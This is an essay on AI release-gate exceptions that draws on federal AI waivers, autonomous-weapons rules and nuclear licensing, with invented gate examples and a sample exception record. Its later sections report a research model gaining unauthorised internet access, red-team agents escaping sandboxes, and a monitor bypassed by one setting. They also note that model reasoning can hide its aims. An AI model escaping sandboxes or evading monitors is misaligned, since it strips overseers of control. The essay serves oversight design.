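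The officer must report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, explaining its scope and supplying the evidence. The officer must also certify each year that the waiver is still valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish a summary and justification of each waiver by 3 April 2026. An agency that keeps AI uses secret must still publish how many of them have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each. The Defense Department must report waivers even though it is exempt from the public inventory of AI uses, but intelligence agencies don't have to report them.

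Some agencies have added their own checks on waivers. The Office of Personnel Management says its governance board, which the agency's director chairs, evaluates waiver requests. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

### How many waivers agencies granted

Federal agencies seem to have issued very few waivers. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April deadline, and most did not mention waivers in their inventories. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes only one in use, at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. According to the inventory entry, the chief AI officer had waived the practice and told OMB, but the part quoted gives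 no reason. The department also classed the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed no waiver.

This count is incomplete. If an inventory doesn't mention waivers, the agency may have granted none or may not have recorded them. To prevent this confusion, M-25-21 requires agencies with no active waivers to say so publicly.

Agencies more often avoided the requirements by deciding that they didn't apply. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact in certain uses, such as hiring, but an agency can decide that a particular use doesn't meet the definition. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Around the deadline, the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it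 from a records management system.

Many of these decisions were probably right, since an assistant that helps staff draft emails doesn't decide anyone's benefits. But even if nine in ten of the 110 were right, agencies would have wrongly exempted 11 uses from the practices, compared with the one waiver that FedScoop describes. Deciding that a use isn't high-impact also takes an agency less work than issuing a waiver. An official documents the decision for the chief AI officer, who sends it to OMB only on request, and nobody has to certify it every year.

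Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, called it confusing for some officials and a possible loophole for others. When software ranks applicants and a manager picks from the top of the list, it is hard to tell whether the ranking or the manager's judgement was the basis for the decision. Friedler would prefer to ask whether AI played any part in the decision. That test would be easier to apply, but it would cover many more harmless uses and probably lead to more waivers.

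*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from OPM's director that encourages agencies to adopt AI, explains how OPM thinks the existing test applies to hiring. An AI summary of a job application is usually not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying documents and justifies the decision from them. If the official only ratifies the AI's output, the use is high-impact even though a human formally approved it. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on officials actually reading the documents. In Anthropic's experiment, programmers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they had formally reviewed them.

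The memo also includes model wording for a waiver request, in which the agency names the practice it wants to skip, explains why, lists the controls that remain in place, and gives the waiver's scope and duration. The agency must keep this request separate from any decision that the use isn't high-impact, because that decision would contradict the request's premise that the requirement applies. The Los Alamos entry is confusing because it combines the two.

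### Missing records without a waiver

Some agencies missed requirements without recording a waiver in their inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished and the monitoring rules as still in development. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in 2025 and that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some required risk information. Uses with missing information may still have had the safeguards, and some agencies filled the gaps later. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses in April and moved four others back to development or retired them.

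The deadline therefore had some effect as a gate, because agencies paused, retired or documented uses that they might otherwise have left alone. The waiver log is a poor measure of that effect. Agencies rarely issue waivers, but they also make exceptions by reclassifying uses or leaving fields blank. A log of AI releases would have the same problem if it left out models whose developers had decided that no threshold applied.

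### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and the directive calls for another high-level review before the military fields it. Some categories are exempt from these reviews, including some supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles.

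The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the directive's reviews by senior officials in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. The first gate is therefore overridable, and the second is harder. The reason is evidently that a war might leave no time for senior officials to meet, but could not make an unlawful weapon acceptable.

The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver, so one granted for an emergency can remain in force after the emergency ends. It also doesn't require the Pentagon to publish waivers. A 2024 law requires annual reports to the congressional defence committees through 2029 that list any weapons with such a waiver, so members of Congress can question waivers that the public never hears about. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most civilian uses, because a public notice could tell an enemy which weapon to expect.

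### Nuclear power plants

US nuclear regulation distinguishes between exceptions that protect the public and exceptions that keep a plant running. Control room staff decide on the first kind. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from its licence in an emergency if the departure is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. The plant must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as soon as practical, and within an hour at most, and file a written report within 60 days.

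An operator can't use this rule to avoid an expensive shutdown; it needs the NRC's agreement for that. The agency can temporarily choose not to enforce a licence condition. It can also amend the licence quickly, without the usual advance public notice, if the change poses no significant hazard and the plant would otherwise have to shut down or cut its output.

The rule on emergency amendments, 10 CFR 50.91, also covers companies that create their own emergencies. An applicant must explain why the emergency arose and why the company couldn't avoid it. If the NRC finds that the company caused the emergency by applying too late, it will refuse to skip the public notice. This directly addresses the flood-plain problem, in which builders put up houses because they expect the government to relent. An AI developer that left its safeguards until launch week would fail the same test, however much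 a delay would then cost.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) twice extended a time limit in the licence of Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona. Each of the plant's reactors has two emergency diesel generators to power safety equipment if the outside electricity supply fails. On 15 December 2016, one of Unit 3's generators broke down during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one working generator. The NRC extended the limit to 21 days on 23 December, while engineers investigated the failure, and to 62 days on 4 January so that they could finish the repair.

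Each extension required a written request from the plant's owner and a safety evaluation by the NRC. The agency then issued an amendment that applied only to this repair, and published a notice that let the public request a hearing afterwards. The plant received two extensions in two weeks, but they differed from the shuttle's repeated waivers because the owner could not grant them, each had an end date, and the generator had to be working again before the last one expired.

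A rough calculation shows the risk the NRC had to weigh. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years, and the remaining generator fails to start one time in 50. The chance of losing both outside power and that generator during the repair is about 1 in 55,000 over 10 days and 1 in 8,800 over 62 days. If the remaining generator shared the first one's fault and failed half the time, the chance would be about 1 in 2,200 over 10 days. Ten days with a shared fault would be about four times as dangerous as 62 days without one, so finding out why the first generator broke mattered more than the length of the extension.

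## How to design a release gate and its exception record

The US nuclear rules specify in advance who can grant an exception, on what grounds and for how long. An AI developer can do the same for its release gates before any model reaches them. Evidence from other fields supports parts of the procedure below, but the specific numbers of days, people and failures are judgements that a developer should expect to revise.

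### Four questions to ask about each gate

| Question | Favours a hard block | Favours overrides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer undo the harm? | No, because the weights are public | Yes, by cutting off access | Reasoning about what a developer can recall |
| How often is a failed gate right? | Often | Rarely | Reviews of overridden hospital warnings |
| Can an independent person decide in time? | Yes, so an outsider can lift a mistaken block | No, and waiting is dangerous | Accident reports, plus judgement |
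| What does delay cost? | A few weeks of sales | Someone's safety | A few hospital studies, plus judgement |

These answers supply the terms of the loss model. Irreversible harm makes *H* large, and a gate that is usually right has a high *p*. Independent reviewers should have a lower *a*, and *D* is the loss from delay. The developer should write down its answers before it has any test results.

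An independent person is one whose pay, job and reputation don't depend on the launch, which rules out the chief executive. Lack of time is seldom a good reason to do without one, because a developer, unlike a pilot, usually has weeks to decide.

The answers often conflict. For example, a gate might guard against irreversible harm but be wrong nine times out of ten. The loss model is most helpful in these cases.

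### Three invented gates

Suppose one company has three gates, and a model or update has just failed each of them.

- The open-weight gate tests whether a model's refusals survive cheap retraining. The company had planned to publish the model's weights.
- The limited-access gate measures hacking skill. The model scored slightly over the limit, and the company wants to offer it to 40 vetted organisations, whose access it can cut off.
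- The quality check runs automatically on every small update and looks for less accurate or badly formatted answers. Most of the updates it fails are harmless.

The table compares a hard block and an overridable gate with a warning that nobody heeds, which has an expected loss of *pH*.

| | Open-weight gate | Limited-access gate | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the failure is right (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
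| Loss from a harmful release (*H*) | 2,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Loss from blocking a safe one (*D*) | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Share of harmful releases that reviewers approve (*a*) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of safe releases that reviewers approve (*b*) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Cost of the override process (*c*) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Expected loss, hard block** | **14** | 9 | 0.98 |
| **Expected loss, overridable gate** | 122.4 | **2.9** | 0.33 |
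| **Expected loss, warning only** | 600 | 5 | **0.10** |

The open-weight gate should be a hard block. Overrides would be worthwhile only if reviewers approved fewer than 2% of harmful models, or if blocking a safe model caused nearly ten times the loss assumed here.

The limited-access gate should be overridable, but only for this kind of release. If the company wanted to sell the same model to anyone, *H* would rise, and the hard block would be better if it exceeded about 250. A gate's strictness should therefore depend on the planned release as well as the test.

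The quality check shouldn't stop updates at all. The review burden is 0.2 per failure, twice the expected harm from letting the failed update through. Engineers could read the failures in a daily report and use them to improve the check. If one rare kind of failure could do serious damage, such as leaking customers' passwords, it needs its own narrow gate so that reviewers don't overlook it among formatting errors.

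A real developer would have to guess most of these figures. It should try the lowest and highest values it finds plausible, and if the same kind of gate is better throughout, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, a reasonable default is a hard block where the harm is irreversible and an overridable gate elsewhere, though this default rests on a judgement about which mistake is worse.

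### Rules for hard blocks

Each additional hard block makes it more likely that a safe model will be stopped. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes three gates, for performance, legal compliance and environmental impact, at each of four stages from data collection to monitoring after release. If all twelve were hard blocks and each independently stopped 5% of acceptable models, together they would stop 46% of acceptable models. A company should keep hard blocks for a handful of severe dangers and word each rule so narrowly that two testers would apply it the same way. Hospital experience gives some support for narrow rules, but limiting hard blocks to a handful is a judgement.

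Catapang also commits to criteria for judging the gates before anyone evaluates them, so nobody can adjust a threshold to suit the results. Developers could copy this practice now, although the gates are still untested.

Before a hard block takes effect, the developer should test it on models it already considers safe and on others that engineers have deliberately made dangerous. Even a gate that passes all 30 safe models in a test could wrongly block nearly 10% of safe models in the long run. Few companies have 30 distinct models to test, and 30 versions of one model are much weaker evidence, so the first estimate of this error rate will be rough.

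Some blocks will still be wrong because the test is broken, much as frozen sensors misled the Airbus near Bilbao. The release team should be able to report a suspected fault, but test maintainers who have no say in the launch date should decide whether it is real. They should describe the fault in terms that would apply to any model, repair it, and rerun the test on earlier models too. OpenAI did something similar with the hacking test it rebuilt for Astra. If a repair changes the result only for the model awaiting release, an outsider should check the repair.

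The developer also needs a waiting period before it can loosen the rule, say 90 days from public notice, while stricter rules can take effect at once. A wait that long would have kept anyone from loosening a rule between OpenAI's August warning about Astra and the model's release. The waiting period must also apply to its own removal, or the board could abolish it and loosen the rule on the same day.

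### Rules for exceptions

Anyone responsible for a release should be able to ask for an exception, but somebody else should decide. Approval should require two people, one who understands the test and one who gains nothing from the launch, such as an independent director. Suppose each would approve 20% of harmful models and 90% of safe ones. If they judge independently, both will approve 4% of harmful models and 81% of safe ones. The second approval adds no protection if that person just follows the first, so each should write down a view before they talk.

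The exception request should compare the result with the original limit, not with the last exception, and explain why a repair or a smaller release wouldn't be enough. It should also include the case against the exception, written by someone who believes it. The antibiotic trial gives some support for letting colleagues read the reasons, but nobody has tested these rules on AI releases.

Every exception needs an end date, but a date isn't enough, because the model can gain new tools or an attacker can find a way past its safeguards before then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an auditor's findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The same rule would suit exceptions, provided someone is assigned to check the assumptions.

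The board, the staff who ran the test and any outside evaluators should hear about an exception before it takes effect, while they can still object. People who took no part in granting the exception should review it afterwards.

### A sample exception record

This record is for the limited-access gate. The company, model and events are invented. A real record would give names as well as job titles.

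| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Exception | First exception to the hacking gate, 9 March 2027, 14:00 |
| Model and release | Model K, hosted by the company, for security teams at 40 hospitals |
| Rule | The limit is 30% of 50 private tasks that involve attacking hardened systems. Exceptions are possible up to 50%; above that, the gate is a hard block. The board set both figures on 12 January 2026. |
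| Result | 17 of 50 tasks on 5 March (34%; 95% confidence interval 22% to 48%) |
| Who asked | Head of hospital security products |
| Reason | Criminals are exploiting a flaw in software that all 40 hospitals use. Model K found and repaired similar flaws in 9 of 10 trials, and the company's current public model did so in 2 of 10. |
| Alternatives | The public model is too weak. Company staff could run Model K on the hospitals' behalf, but could help only six hospitals a week. |
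| Case against | The head of hacking tests believes that longer tests would raise the score, and that criminals could reach the model through a stolen hospital account. |
| Decision | Approved for 30 days under the conditions below |
| Who decided | The chief safety officer and an independent director with no shares in the company. Each wrote an opinion before they met; both opinions are attached. |
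| Assumptions | Only named users have access. No further test puts the score above 50%. At least one hospital still has the flaw. |
| Conditions | Every user signs in with a physical security key. The company logs all requests. An engineer on duty can cut off access within ten minutes. |
| Expiry | 8 April 2027, 14:00, or as soon as an assumption fails. Renewal needs a new record, judged against the original 30% limit. |
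| Who knows | The board's safety committee, the testing staff and the embedded evaluators, before access began; the government's AI testing body, the same day |
| Public notice | Summary by 8 April, without the flaw's name until all 40 hospitals have repaired it |
| Checks | The head of security operations confirms the assumptions daily and the conditions on 16 and 30 March. |
| Review | Two outside experts grade the decision by 10 May. They read the evidence before the company's reason. |
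| Outcome | The head of security operations adds this at expiry: hospitals helped, misuse found, conditions broken. |

With only 50 tasks, a score of 34% can't show whether the model is really over the limit, so it makes sense to let people weigh the hospitals' need. A score of 80% would leave no such doubt, but a manager under pressure could still cite the same need to justify an override. The hard ceiling prevents this by ruling out overrides above 50%. Where to set the ceiling is also a judgement.

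### Figures to track and publish

A developer should track the number of failed gates, exception requests, approvals and refusals, and the share of approvals that outside reviewers judged right. Because a count of exceptions alone can mislead, as the federal waiver logs showed, it should also count the less visible ways past a gate, such as deciding that no gate applies, repairing a test or amending a rule.

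Too few real cases arise to reveal *a* and *b*, but an exercise with invented files would give a rough estimate.

The right test for a rising override rate depends on how often the gate fails. If an automated check's override rate rises from 20% to 30% over 200 failures, the increase is more than three standard errors, so someone should investigate. But if a release gate normally has one exception a year, three or more would occur by chance in about 8% of years, so a simple count is more practical. A second exception to the same gate within 12 months could trigger an outside review, with no third exception until the review is finished.

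The reviewers should examine both the overrides and the failures that people accepted without overriding the gate. If most of the overrides were right, the company should repair the gate or reduce it to a warning. If many were wrong, it needs different approvers or a hard block. Making a gate a hard block just because people keep overriding it could make a bad test permanent.

The company should publish the number of exceptions even when it is zero, a summary of each within about a month, and any amendment before it takes effect. Some details will have to stay secret. METR dealt with this in its November assessment of Anthropic by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

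### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Some dangers develop too quickly for this paperwork. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system for models in training or testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each small piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

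This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. If staff are unsure whether the model is dangerous, the work stops. But it isn't a hard block, because the same staff can clear the alert, and someone who dreads halting an expensive run may be more inclined to believe it's a false alarm.

The model also keeps running while they investigate. If the alert and the investigation each take the full half hour, the activity could continue for an hour after the monitors first detected it. Pausing first would be safer but would interrupt more harmless work. If one top-priority alert in 20 is real, pausing first is better whenever half an hour of a real breach does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless half-hour pause. A model breaking into other companies' computers could easily do that much harm.

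The rule also depends on what the monitors can detect. OpenAI requires the monitoring system for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Its earlier monitoring had missed some runs of this kind. Fortune (2026) also cites research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real aims, so staff could clear an alert because the model's explanation was convincing.

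OpenAI has since automated part of the response. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before training resumed in October, OpenAI had its own AI agents attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

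On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training now takes place offline and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff no longer have half an hour to investigate this kind of breach while the model runs. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the August rule let staff take about 50 times as long to decide whether to give one.

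A developer could use the same approach after release. If monitors flagged customers for bypassing a critical safeguard, the system would restrict access at once, and staff would restore it after showing the alert was false.

### Evaluators inside the company

The best person to approve or refuse an exception would be independent and already know the evidence. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer come closest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model happens too late, because problems like the Hugging Face incident arise much earlier in development.

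*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial of this approach. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single software setting let an agent avoid them completely. Someone testing the finished model from outside would have had little chance of finding this workaround.

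Anthropic now gives a METR team ongoing access similar to that of employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own conclusions, and the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on more limited terms.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest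 reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, so it is more a contractor than a check on the company.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. One restriction matters especially for exception records. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a failed test, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, though Apollo could then report the refusal. The terms are still better than in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to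 approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evaluators like these could hold the override, so that no exception took effect without their consent. They would know the evidence and could decide within days. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. More staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could ease the first two problems. The third is more serious, because a company that can dismiss the evaluator can also take back the override.

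Meat inspectors have a much stronger position than AI evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that US law forbids slaughtering animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. A slaughterhouse that expelled its inspector would have to stop work, whereas an AI developer that ended an evaluator's contract could continue.

Until the law gives evaluators similar protection, they are better suited to observing exceptions than to granting them. They should hear of each exception before it takes effect and be free to publish a dissent. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company's own oversight fails. A developer could also let evaluators delay a disputed release for 14 days so that the board has time to consider their objection and act on it, though nobody knows yet whether 14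 days is the right length. People don't judge their own work reliably, so if evaluators are ever allowed to approve exceptions, a different organisation should review those decisions.

### What a developer can't do alone

A developer can sort its gates, test them, keep honest exception records and invite evaluators without anyone's permission. But it can't stop its future leaders from abandoning these practices or make its rivals adopt them.

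| Task | What a developer can do alone | What needs a regulator or a law |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a hard block in place | Adopt a waiting period for changes | Forbid the board to remove the block |
| Lift a mistaken block | Ask outside experts to check the test | Give an official the power to lift it, with published reasons |
| Keep exceptions honest | Publish summaries and pay for reviews | Inspect unredacted records and punish omissions |
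| Protect evaluators | Promise access and editorial control | Make their presence a condition of continuing work |
| Hold rivals to the same limit | Make a voluntary agreement | Enforce the same minimum for every developer |

Anthropic reports that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 goes further because, according to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. These audits should expose a company that ignores its own framework, but not one whose framework sets lenient thresholds.

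An audit's reliability also depends on the auditor, and a developer that chooses and pays its own has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They caution that nobody can yet carry out the most demanding audits they describe, which at the highest level would rule out serious deception by the company.

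Regulators don't need to control every gate. The best place to start with a legal block is the release of model weights, because no later order can recall weights once they are published.
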